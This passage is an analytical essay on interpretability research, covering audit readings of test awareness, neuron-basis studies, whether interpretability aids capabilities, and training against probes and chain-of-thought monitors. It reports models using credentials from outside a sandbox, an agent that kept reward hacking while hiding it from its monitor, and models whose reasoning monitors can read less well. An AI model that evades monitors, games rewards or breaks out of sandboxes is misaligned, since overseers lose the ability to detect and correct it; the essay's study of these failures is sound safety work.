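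Nobody could have produced that figure from the transcripts alone, and Anthropic published it about a product it was launching. But the figure is hard to use because, as cheema points out, the system card gives little or no estimate of how much test awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it suspects a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is, and a reader can't tell by how much. Since both the readings and the judge are Anthropic's own, the 43% can't be compared with figures for GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 either.

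The gap matters for other results in the same release. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running code, that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1. Some of that improvement could come from Mythos 5.2 being better at recognizing tests. That probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because test awareness rose by only eight percentage points between the two models, although Anthropic measured it on a different set of transcripts.

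Access to activations is likely to become more valuable, because outsiders can learn less from a model's output when it writes down less of its reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cited OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. Lindsey's team also investigates incidents in which Claude has misbehaved, where the central question is often what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access comparable to that of staff, could in principle read the same activations without working for the company.

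### What outsiders found without it

The computer scientist Siva Reddy wrote, in a post collected by the link site Backlist, that Google DeepMind's team had "rediscovered our year old work" in its Gemini study. He said that work had shown that SFT matters more for alignment than RL from human feedback. If he is right, outsiders had already found the general pattern, but only Google could show that it holds for Gemini.

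The best test of whether access is necessary comes from two studies of neurons from the autumn of 2026, one by an outside company and one by Anthropic. A neuron in a language model computes a number from the activations it receives, then adds its own fixed direction to the model's activations, scaled by that number. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, which is the problem sparse autoencoders were meant to avoid.

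Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the problem was mostly an illusion. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and earlier started a project at OpenAI to explain neurons automatically. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, his team counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and between 2% and 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata says the exact share depends on where researchers draw the line for weak activations and what they count as one thing.

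In 2023 the OpenAI project had managed to interpret only 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL. As thezvi objects in *I Can See Everything*, the rise from 1.7% to 90% is misleading because the model and the way of counting both changed. It is fairer to compare results for GPT-2 XL alone. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata's new estimate for that model is about 70%, based on a random sample of 500 neurons, which is still a very large increase.

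Goodfire followed the essay with measurements on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. A judge model that saw only the description could tell random text from passages that would make the neuron fire, with 95% accuracy. This is better evidence than a count of neurons that look interpretable, because the judge would do badly with a vague or mistaken description.

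Anthropic's study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), appeared on 23 November, a little over five weeks after Cammarata's essay. Shone and Dunlap examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure doesn't measure the same thing as Cammarata's, because they counted individual cases and Cammarata counted neurons. One neuron in their study adds the name "John" both when a text concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it concerns the writer of John's Gospel. The neuron seems to mix two subjects if judged by what makes it fire, but it contributes the same thing each time.

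That neuron is in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also used open-weight models to test whether neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods did. Anthropic's access gave it no visible advantage on this question, since it published later than Goodfire and on models that anyone can download, although it may have unreleased results on Claude.

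Goodfire is not a typical outsider, however. Cammarata learned the subject at OpenAI, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026 and that it has extracted activations from a trillion-parameter model. Most university groups have far less computing power. That will matter less if neurons turn out to be good enough, because they need no extra training, unlike sparse autoencoders.

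Companies can also share what their computing power produces. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is a free set of interpretability tools for Gemma 3, the company's open-weight models, in every size from 270 million to 27 billion weights. It includes sparse autoencoders for every layer and transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation using a small number of simpler features. Some of the tools are for the chat versions, so that outsiders can study why a model refuses a request or whether its chain of thought matches its internal state. To make the tools, the company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion weights in total. Outsiders benefit from this computing power, but only on models much smaller than Gemini.

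Outsiders can also use methods developed inside the companies. Anthropic's J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used, reads the intermediate concepts that a model holds in a kind of working memory while it processes text. Ferreira da Silva notes that researchers have replicated many of the key results on the open model Qwen3.6-27B. Anthropic also asked an outside researcher to write a public review of the work, *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. The reviewer expected the J-lens to be useful in limited ways, mainly for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour during audits.

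The neuron results have drawn criticism from inside the large companies. Nanda, who still leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's essay interesting but "not a significant update", and thought its definition of a single-meaning neuron was too loose. Nanda also doubts that explaining neurons one by one can guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron that looks harmless could do something dangerous in combination with another. These objections don't rely on inside knowledge, and an outsider could test them on Qwen.

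Access also matters for learning whether the results hold for the most capable models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but regretted that outsiders have no idea whether its techniques apply to company models, whose architectures are secret, though the writer thought at least some of the work would carry over. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could each find out by running Goodfire's tests on their own models. The Anthropic study took its examples from open-weight models, so it does not answer the question for Claude.

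## Whether interpretability research makes models more capable

Understanding a machine usually makes it easier to improve. If that holds for language models, interpretability researchers may be helping their colleagues build stronger models, even if they don't intend to. Anyone who thinks more capable models are dangerous has to count this as a drawback of the research.

Interpretability research could make models more capable in five ways. Engineers might apply a finding, use interpretability tools to debug a model or its training data, or work with interpretability researchers on new architectures. They might also gain better intuitions about how networks behave, and people trained in interpretability might move to capabilities teams. Only the first has a well-documented example, and there is no public evidence that any of the five has produced a large gain in a frontier model. But companies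 keep most of their capabilities work secret, so such a gain could have happened without outsiders knowing.

### Induction heads and the search for a cheaper transformer

A transformer's attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State-space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of the text. They need much less computation on long texts, but in 2022 they were clearly worse than transformers at language.

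Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used two small tests to look for the reason. Both require something close to what an induction head does when it continues a pattern from earlier in the text. In the "induction head" test, a special marker appears in a string of symbols and again at the end, and the model has to name the symbol that followed it the first time. In "associative recall", the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and has to answer "2". The figures are percentages of correct answers from two-layer models. S4D and Gated State Spaces are older state-space designs, and H3 is the new one.

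| Design | Induction head test | Associative recall test |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The older designs could not reliably look up information from earlier in the text. H3 fixes this by multiplying the running summaries with signals from the current token, which lets the model compare that token with what it has stored. Fu and colleagues then showed that the change also improved results on a real language benchmark.

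The teams behind some new architectures have explicitly credited interpretability research. In 2022 Anthropic published a second paper on induction heads, which offered early evidence that they might account for most in-context learning in large models. As *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) documents, the H3 team described their sketch of an attention model that solves associative recall as "inspired by the construction" in Anthropic's paper. The team behind Hyena, a later architecture that builds on H3, acknowledged that the work "would not have been possible without" research on the mechanisms of transformers, among other things. Safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan checked with the teams behind two such papers and report in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) that the induction-heads work was a core motivation.

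The H3 team mostly borrowed a good question to ask of a new architecture from Anthropic's paper on induction heads. The mathematics came from elsewhere, including HiPPO, an earlier method for compressing a long sequence into a summary. The associative-recall test was also older than Anthropic's paper. So Fu and colleagues might well have found the same weakness without induction heads, perhaps a little later.

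Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have not announced a frontier model built on H3 or Hyena, but they don't publish their architectures, so outsiders can't rule one out. In September 2023 Chan wrote that several capabilities papers had credited interpretability, but that as far as he knew none had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. He attributed this to the "bitter lesson", the observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat clever hand-built structure, though there are exceptions, such as attention. Chan added that because so few ideas of this kind succeed, each failure is weak evidence, and a single success could matter a great deal.

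The line of research continued. *Zoology* (2023), which studies how well efficient language models recall earlier text, cites H3, Hyena and the induction-heads paper. Tri Dao, one of the H3 team, went on to co-create Mamba, another state-space design, and several open-weight models now combine state-space layers with ordinary attention. Interpretability research may have contributed a little to those models, though Dao's collaborators were working on state-space models before Anthropic published anything on induction heads.

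### Debugging models and data

In an early success, Chris Olah and two colleagues found in 2016 why computer-generated pictures used to show faint checkerboard patterns. A common type of layer wrote to some pixels more often than to their neighbours. Enlarging the image first and then applying an ordinary layer removed most of the pattern. This simple fix made the models better, but it came from thinking about the arithmetic of one layer, which is very different from reverse engineering a trained network.

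For language models, the best-known case is hypothetical. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users excessively. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, notes in *On optimism for interpretability* that OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that something was "off", and argues that good tools could have traced that feeling to a concrete change in the model. But OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease, so a better tool might not have changed the decision. Fixing the problem would have improved the product but hardly made the model more capable.

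Ordinary experiments are a strong competitor here. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team wanted to know why Gemini doubted the date, it swapped answers in the training data and retrained the model, with no need to read a single activation. A company could in principle use interpretability to pick the data that most improves a benchmark score. But one LessWrong commenter thought the method would be expensive to develop and run on large models, and that researchers can already guess quite well which data will help. (LessWrong is the discussion site where much of this argument has taken place.)

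Christopher Potts of Stanford University is more optimistic. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he argues that the field does more than analyse models, because the best interpretability techniques tend to be ones that can also improve them directly. Hobbhahn and Chan similarly predicted in 2023 that engineers could fine-tune a network much faster if they could reliably detect whether it had learned a given concept. That is plausible, and companies have begun to try probes and steering during training, which brings its own risks. But faster fine-tuning can serve a safety goal as easily as a commercial one, so the success of such a tool would not by itself show that interpretability had made models more capable.

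### Architectures that are easier to read

Anthropic has a project on which interpretability researchers and model builders work together. Its job advertisement for interpretability engineers and its *Research Scientist, Interpretability* advertisement both mention an "Interpretability Architectures project that involves collaborating with Pretraining". Neither describes the project's purpose, but the preceding sentence is about using the team's work to make Anthropic's models safer, and the name suggests an attempt to design models whose workings are easier to understand. That would have to involve Pretraining, because an architecture has to be chosen before training starts.

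A project like this could raise capabilities in two ways. Researchers might stumble on a more efficient design, or they might learn enough about how ordinary models waste capacity to help Pretraining fix it. Hobbhahn and Chan took the second possibility seriously. They wrote that a breakthrough in understanding superposition, the way networks appear to store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them, might cut the computation transformers need by a factor of ten. They thought a method that only lists the overlapping concepts, as sparse autoencoders do, was less likely to have this effect than a deeper understanding of the transformer itself.

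Hobbhahn and Chan, however, knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more efficient or more capable. The most encouraging case was SoLU, a change to the function inside each neuron that let Anthropic make models somewhat more interpretable with almost no loss in performance. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers whose opinions they collected, wrote that methods for making networks more interpretable usually make them perform worse. In 2025, OpenAI found the same trade-off in small transformers in which nearly every weight is zero. Their circuits were easier to follow, but the models needed far more computing power than ordinary ones of similar ability.

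The neuron studies from late 2026 may weaken the case for special architectures, since Cammarata estimates that most neurons in ordinary models already have one main function. But the same finding could help engineers identify which parts of a model contribute little, and they could apply it to existing designs immediately.

Public material from Google DeepMind shows no sign of an equivalent project. If any of the Anthropic project's results reached production models, the names on its internal reports would help show whether that was because they were easier to read or because they were cheaper.

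### What engineers learn from reading the research

The most cited argument that companies fund interpretability for its side effects is an analogy to the space race, which took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, posted on LessWrong in 2024, suggests this spending made sense because landing a rocket on a chosen spot on the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. It argues that interpretability similarly helps companies notice where their models are inefficient, while the researchers believe they are doing pure safety work. The post urges researchers to ask who will cite their work, rather than whether they can imagine a good use for it.

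The history is less certain than it looks. One commenter pointed out that launch vehicles took less than half of the Apollo budget, that spacecraft are of little use for delivering nuclear weapons, and that NASA tended to adapt existing military rockets. The writer conceded that most of NASA's work had no direct military use, but still doubted that NASA would have received nearly as much money without the link to national security.

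The more important objection was that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that would not have happened anyway. Another commenter was willing to bet that this was wrong, because Olah's work had shaped how a huge number of people think about neural networks. The commenter compared the work to *Linear Algebra Done Right*, a textbook that many of the best researchers love. The book has probably led to some advances, though nobody can name one.

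The sceptic replied that companies tend to underfund research whose benefits spread thinly over a whole field, so those benefits can't explain why companies pay for interpretability. The sceptic added that the intuitions that matter most for capabilities seem to come from elsewhere.

A comment in a separate LessWrong discussion sets out what those places are. Its best example is Chinchilla, a model that DeepMind, as the company was then called, published in 2022. The computing power needed to train a transformer is roughly

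C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that most of any extra computing power should go into a larger N. DeepMind found that N and D should grow in equal proportion, so a company with four times the computing power should double both. It tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat the company's earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, at about the same computing cost. The gain came from correcting a flaw in how the earlier study had compared training runs, and nobody had to look inside either network.

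The comment's writer also points to some standard tricks for adjusting weights during training, which come from decades-old mathematics, and to the transformer, which came from thinking about what modern chips do well. The writer compares studying individual circuits to befriending random citizens in order to run an economy, which would teach you something, though interest rates and tariffs should come first.

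All of these examples date from a time when interpretability was too weak to offer much, and the commenter declined to discuss current ones. They are therefore better evidence about the past than about the next few years. Interpretability research is unlikely to advance capabilities by accident when a hundred well-funded people are already working on them directly. The commenter accepted that interpretability might yield real capabilities insights once it starts working, but expected it to remain less efficient than direct capabilities work.

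A survey could measure how much engineers have absorbed from interpretability. Two people commenting on Hobbhahn and Chan's post discussed one but did not run it. They considered betting on whether any of Olah's interpretability work would make the top ten if good machine-learning engineers listed what to read to get better at their jobs. The commenter who doubted it offered even odds. The other thought Olah's work was influential but would accept only two-to-one odds in their own favour, because the top ten is a high bar. So even the commenter who thought the work was influential was not very confident, at least about practical engineering.

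### People who change teams

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the rocket post had the wrong mechanism. In his view, the main commercial incentive behind mechanistic interpretability is that it trains people for ordinary machine-learning jobs better than any other kind of alignment research. Companies know how to judge such work, and junior researchers know that it keeps well-paid careers open. Habryka thought this was one reason Anthropic and Google DeepMind support internships and mentoring in the field.

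Anthropic's advertisement for interpretability engineers shows the overlap in skills. Its sample projects include speeding up model training and spreading it across many chips, which pretraining engineers also do. The salary range is the same as the one Anthropic advertised for pretraining scaling. Equal pay makes it easier to move in either direction, but it also removes one reason to leave interpretability.

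The advertisement calls for five to ten or more years of experience building software but only "some experience" of AI research. Anyone who meets that description could probably already get a job on a capabilities team, so hiring them into interpretability takes a capable engineer away from building models, at least for a while. Habryka's argument applies better to students and junior researchers, who do learn these skills on the job.

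Clear examples of researchers moving from interpretability to capabilities work are scarce. Among prominent figures, Nicholas Joseph is the closest, but he moved to pretraining from general safety work rather than interpretability. Counting how many members of interpretability teams later joined capabilities teams, and comparing that with other safety researchers, would be a much better test than any individual career, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

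One commenter, drawing partly on personal experience, agreed that a lot of safety work at AI companies happens for commercial reasons and does little to reduce the risk of AI takeover. But the commenter doubted that interpretability gets more money because of its direct commercial benefit, and guessed that commercial benefit accounts for less than half the funding of the staff who work on takeover risk. The commenter thought it unlikely that Google DeepMind hires interpretability researchers in the hope that they will move to capabilities work, but plausible that Anthropic does this with junior hires on its interpretability team. The commenter added that many people may enter interpretability to build their careers, even if no company planned it.

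The sceptic in the rocket thread preferred a more mundane explanation for the field's popularity. Interpretability offers projects of manageable size and quick feedback, while many other alignment problems are vague and discouraging. The sceptic thought researchers were working where progress was easiest rather than where it was most needed, which is a real problem but can happen without any commercial plot.

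Companies have commercial hopes for interpretability research, and Anthropic has been open about this. In his 2025 essay on interpretability, Amodei argues mostly from safety. He says many AI risks exist because nobody can see how models reach their answers, so nobody can rule out harmful behaviour in advance. He also wants to use interpretability to win business in industries where customers need explanations for decisions. That would make Claude easier to sell without making it smarter, and it gives Anthropic a reason to fund the work even if none of the five routes to capabilities ever improves models much.

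### The dispute over publishing

H3 alarmed some people in AI safety, which prompted Hobbhahn and Chan to ask whether researchers should publish interpretability findings. Publication brings in new researchers, exposes mistakes and helps people get jobs. But it cannot be undone, and most readers of machine-learning papers care more about capabilities than alignment. Hobbhahn and Chan proposed sharing the riskiest work only with a few trusted people and publishing the rest widely. They judged the risk to be very low for one more circuit in a known model and low for probes. They thought a basic insight into how networks work could be much riskier, because it might change how everyone builds them.

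They also conceded that as interpretability becomes more useful for safety, it probably becomes more useful for capabilities too, so the lack of capabilities gains might only mean that the research was not yet good enough to help with anything.

A contributor who signed as Lucius took this argument further. He thought proper alignment requires understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, in ordinary code, that performs about as well as GPT-2. Anyone who could do that would probably also know how to build much better models, so he wanted researchers to agree on confidentiality rules early, before they had anything dangerous to hide.

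Neel Nanda disagreed about priorities. He accepted that direct effects like the one on H3 were a concern, but thought that trying to track indirect ones would paralyse the field. He cared more about what researchers chose to study, and feared a culture that gave the most status to making models better. He thought a project that would do harm if published was usually the wrong project, and that newcomers worried far too much about all this.

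Nate Soares, who has long argued that advanced AI could be catastrophic, wanted a large interpretability community that shared its results freely but only among members, who would promise not to use them to make models more capable. He did not want to make the field private immediately. In a separate post, he guessed that it was not yet near any insight that would significantly improve models, and that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected serious capabilities gains to appear before interpretability became good enough to prevent a catastrophe, so researchers would have to stop sharing results publicly before then.

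Soares' plan is hard to apply to researchers whose employer also builds frontier models. One commenter noted that Anthropic, then the largest publisher of interpretability research, had made no commitment to avoid advancing capabilities. Another replied that this was true of the company but not of its interpretability team. But even a researcher who promises not to use a finding can't easily promise that colleagues won't. If a company that trains frontier models keeps a finding secret from the public, that may even be the worst arrangement from Soares' point of view, because its own model builders could still use the finding while outside safety researchers could not.

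By early 2023, Anthropic had a procedure for deciding what research to publish. Olah wrote that the company considered no area of research automatically safe, weighed each release's safety benefit against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and sent difficult cases to a formal review. He thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic considered safe. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't tell how often the review has stopped a release.

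Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether new insights would help capabilities more than alignment. One commenter on the H3 case study argued that most uses of any new insight will be for capabilities, since far more people work on capabilities than on alignment and the work is easier. The commenter proposed aiming research narrowly at things like a model's values, so that any use it found would probably be for alignment. Another commenter countered that if there are already many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add almost nothing, whereas a first workable approach to an alignment problem could be very valuable. Narrow research is also less likely to reveal problems nobody knew to look for. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) is more pessimistic, arguing that the field had shown little power to predict how models behave and could still prove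 useful for capabilities if it succeeded.

The evidence since then slightly favours the people who wanted to publish. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire have released a great deal of interpretability research, including tools that anyone can use, and no frontier developer has publicly credited a major capabilities gain to it. The neuron studies of 2026 provide a new test because they greatly reduce the resources needed to interpret a network and their methods are public. If Hobbhahn and Chan were right that safety and capabilities benefits rise together, efficiency gains should start to appear in open-weight models over the next year or two.

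But the absence of public credit is weak evidence, because a company with a valuable trick has good reason not to say where it came from. Tan (2026) suspects that the companies hold an "internal warehouse" of alignment research that they can never publish because it is too close to post-training secrets, and suggests this may be why Anthropic's account of how it shapes Claude's motivations was so thin. Tan is guessing, and is writing about alignment research in general. If the same is true of interpretability, the published papers are a skewed sample that leaves out the findings most useful for building models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could each reduce the uncertainty without revealing a method by stating whether any change to how they train their released models began with an interpretability result.

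## Using interpretability tools during training

Interpretability tools can test a finished model or help shape one during training. People who both build and study models are best placed to use the tools for both purposes, but using a tool in training can make it less reliable as a test. For example, a probe for deception is informative as long as training hasn't rewarded the model for scoring well on it. After that, a good score could mean that the model has become more honest, or only that the probe no longer detects its deception.

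### Persona vectors

Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors is a simple example, because researchers can use the same measurement before, during and after training. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can find the direction from only a written description of the trait. The software gets the model to produce some answers that show the trait and some that don't, then takes the difference between their average activations as the direction. Researchers have since used the same procedure to find ten vectors, one for each end of each "Big Five" personality dimension, and combined them by arithmetic to control several traits at once.

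After training, engineers can monitor the trait by measuring how far the model's activations lie along the direction v. They can also suppress it by steering the activations in the opposite direction. According to the textbook, this is useful because fine-tuning can change a model's character in unwanted ways.

Engineers can also use v earlier. They can run training examples through the model and flag those that lie far along the direction before the model learns from them. Or they can steer the model towards the unwanted trait during training and stop steering when training ends. Because the steering supplies the trait, the training data puts less pressure on the weights to produce it.

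These uses affect the test differently. Monitoring a finished model doesn't change it. Flagging data affects what the model learns, but only through the choice of examples. Steering during training acts on the same activations that v later measures, so a low reading afterwards is weaker evidence than a low reading from a model trained without steering.

### Probe scores as rewards

Goodfire wants to make interpretability a routine part of training. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, sets out the plan in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026). He describes current training as guesswork, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust something and train again. He gives the example of a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on it teaches the model both habits. A sparse autoencoder can show which features each training update would strengthen,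 and Goodfire is developing algorithms that would let developers teach the arithmetic without the pirate talk.

Goodfire's first demonstration was more modest. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that models make confidently. Hallucinations are hard to train away because reinforcement learning needs far more fact-checks than people or web-searching models can cheaply provide. But a model's activations often contain signs that a claim is wrong even as the model makes it.

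The researchers collected answers to fact-heavy prompts from Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's open-weight models. Gemini 2.5, with web search, labelled the claims as true or false, and the researchers trained probes on those labels. One probe finds the claims in an answer and another classifies each as a hallucination or not. When the second probe flags a claim, the model writes several possible corrections or retractions. Two more probes score these, and the scores become the reward. The reward probes use activations from a frozen copy of the original model, so training cannot alter the activations they score.

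About 360 training steps cost roughly $2,500, which would have paid for three to five steps with Gemini as the judge. On 999 prompts kept out of training, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations. Goodfire's rough breakdown of that reduction follows.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| Early corrections prevent later errors in the same answer | 35 |
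| Corrections and retractions fix individual claims | 12.5 |

Only the first row shows a change in what the model does unaided; the others depend on running the probes while the model writes. The trained model had 31% fewer hallucinations without corrections in its text. The original model did about as well with probes and corrections but no reinforcement learning. So a company could get roughly half the benefit without training on a probe.

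The probes also worked equally well on the trained model, which is the most important result for the conflict between training and testing. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, calls this "only a first data point". The result is encouraging, but hallucination is a fairly easy test. A probe for deception has to work on a model that may be trying to mislead its developers, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would.

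### What a silent probe is worth

A company that trains on a probe could lose much of its ability to detect deceptive models. As an invented example, suppose a tenth of all models are deceptive, and a probe catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of honest models. Training on the probe then cuts its catch rate to 30% and changes nothing else.

| Out of 1,000 models | Before training on the probe | After |
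|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, probe raises the alarm | 90 | 30 |
| Deceptive, probe silent | 10 | 70 |
| Honest, probe raises the alarm | 45 | 45 |
| Honest, probe silent | 855 | 855 |
| Chance of deception if the probe is silent | 10 / 865 = 1.2% | 70 / 925 = 7.6% |

Without a probe, the chance of deception would be 10%. Before training, deception was far less likely than that when the probe didn't fire, but after training it is only slightly less likely. The company might not notice, because total alarms fall from 135 to 75, which it could easily take as a sign that training had made its models more honest.

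Training on the probe is meant to make models honest, and it might work on some of them. With a catch rate of 30%, training would have to reduce the number of deceptive models from 100 to about 16 before a probe that flagged nothing was as reassuring as it was before training. Whether a company should train on a probe therefore depends on how much deception the training removes and how much it weakens the probe. To measure either, the company needs a second test that wasn't used in training, or models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive.

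### The argument over training on model internals

Training against a monitor can teach a model to evade it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made this argument in 2022. In March 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, turned it into a rule that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on what an interpretability technique finds inside it. Dario Amodei's 2025 essay on interpretability discusses using the field similarly, as a "test set" that developers keep out of training and use to check the result.

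The dispute intensified in February 2026, when people in AI safety criticised Goodfire's plans. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Nanda mainly argued that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and that it's unclear why it should be acceptable to train on outputs but not on activations. Some aims may be easier to specify using a model's internals, such as that it shouldn't behave well only because it knows someone is watching. Nanda didn't know whether companies should use these methods on frontier models, but thought it would be a mistake not to find out.

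Nanda also doubted that interpretability tools yet provided much of a test to protect, since no lie detector seemed trustworthy and the interpretability results in Anthropic's system cards seemed experimental. That point is weaker now, because the audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in November included interpretability readings.

One commenter objected that developers need a detector that training has never touched. If training removes bad behaviour from a model's outputs, researchers can still check its chain of thought, then its activations. If they have trained on the activations too, they have nothing left to check. The commenter also expected companies to assume that a useful method was safe until proven otherwise. Nanda answered that interpretability includes many techniques, so others might still work if one fails, and that outside researchers could easily test for damage.

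They also disagreed about how soon this might matter. Nanda thought adding such methods to a frontier company's training software would be a "massive pain" and therefore unlikely without large gains, while another commenter estimated it would take a few days. If the second estimate is closer, the main barrier is company policy, and the research Nanda wants is more urgent.

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, took a narrower position in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He agreed that the straightforward version of this training is almost certainly a bad idea for language models, but argued that human compassion works in a similar way. The brain rewards or punishes us according to what we believe about a friend's feelings, even when the friend is far away. In his account, this is less likely to corrupt the signal because beliefs and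 desires sit in different parts of the brain and learn in different ways. Language models have no such division, so the argument supports research on new designs more than training today's models on probes.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (April 2026) proposes a compromise in which developers train on some measures of good behaviour and reserve others for evaluation. It cites a few results suggesting that training may be safe if the measures are strong and varied enough. The post also discusses the view of the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who objects even to rewarding answers that look good to human judges, which every company that trains frontier models already does.

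There is little direct evidence to settle this. Goodfire's result concerns false claims in one mid-sized model, and the best-known evidence of harm comes from monitoring the chain of thought, which is a different kind of monitoring.

### Why companies try not to train on the chain of thought

In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, which Mowshowitz recounts, a second model checked an AI agent's chain of thought for signs of reward hacking on coding tasks. This monitor could be far more accurate than one that saw only the agent's actions. When OpenAI made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the agent at first became more capable and cheated no more than before. After further training, it still cheated at a fairly high rate, but the monitor no longer detected it. OpenAI recommended against putting strong pressure on the chains of thought of frontier models.

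In January 2026 this became something like an industry norm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, advises developers in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) not to train chains of thought to "look nice", other things being equal. It argues that standard models can't carry out long sequences of reasoning without writing them down, so a monitor can catch plans that need such reasoning. But it allows other considerations to override the norm. For example, rewarding a model for each sound step of its reasoning could improve safety, even though it means training on the chain of thought.

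The forum also declines to recommend that companies publish raw chains of thought, because public attention would create pressure to tidy them up. This is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders more dependent on what the companies report.

The companies have not always managed to follow the policy. OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) that graders had seen chains of thought in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. A new automated system found the error. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, reviewed the analysis and mostly agreed with it.

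Anthropic made a similar mistake, which affected around 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) counts at least one separate earlier incident. Redwood estimated that one person could have noticed the problem in a few hours and set up a process to prevent it in a couple of weeks. Redwood also pointed out that Anthropic relied little on chains of thought in its risk report, so the company may have worked harder on safeguards it considered more important. Redwood wrote that OpenAI seemed to have avoided the problem, but OpenAI's own disclosure contradicts this.

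Google DeepMind has studied when developers can safely train on the chain of thought. It does not appear to have published a comparable check of Gemini's own training runs.

### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning

Hiding the chain of thought from graders may not be enough to keep it useful for monitoring. In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning. In the main tests, Astra performs a task, a second model answers a question about what Astra did, and OpenAI checks whether the answer is correct.

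A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. Much of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some nearly empty, that left out evidence the monitor needed. A monitor that read everything also generally did worse on Astra, while one that read only actions did better.

OpenAI also measured how well Astra can control its chain of thought when told to write it in a particular style, such as all lowercase. Developers want a low score, because reasoning that a model can shape at will is weaker evidence of what it is doing. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. OpenAI had earlier found that this control fell by more than a factor of ten as a small Olmo 3 model went through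 reinforcement learning, but in Astra it rose during that stage.

OpenAI is "fairly confident" that graders put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, and does not blame the architecture. The rise went along with Astra's growing ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning, but OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

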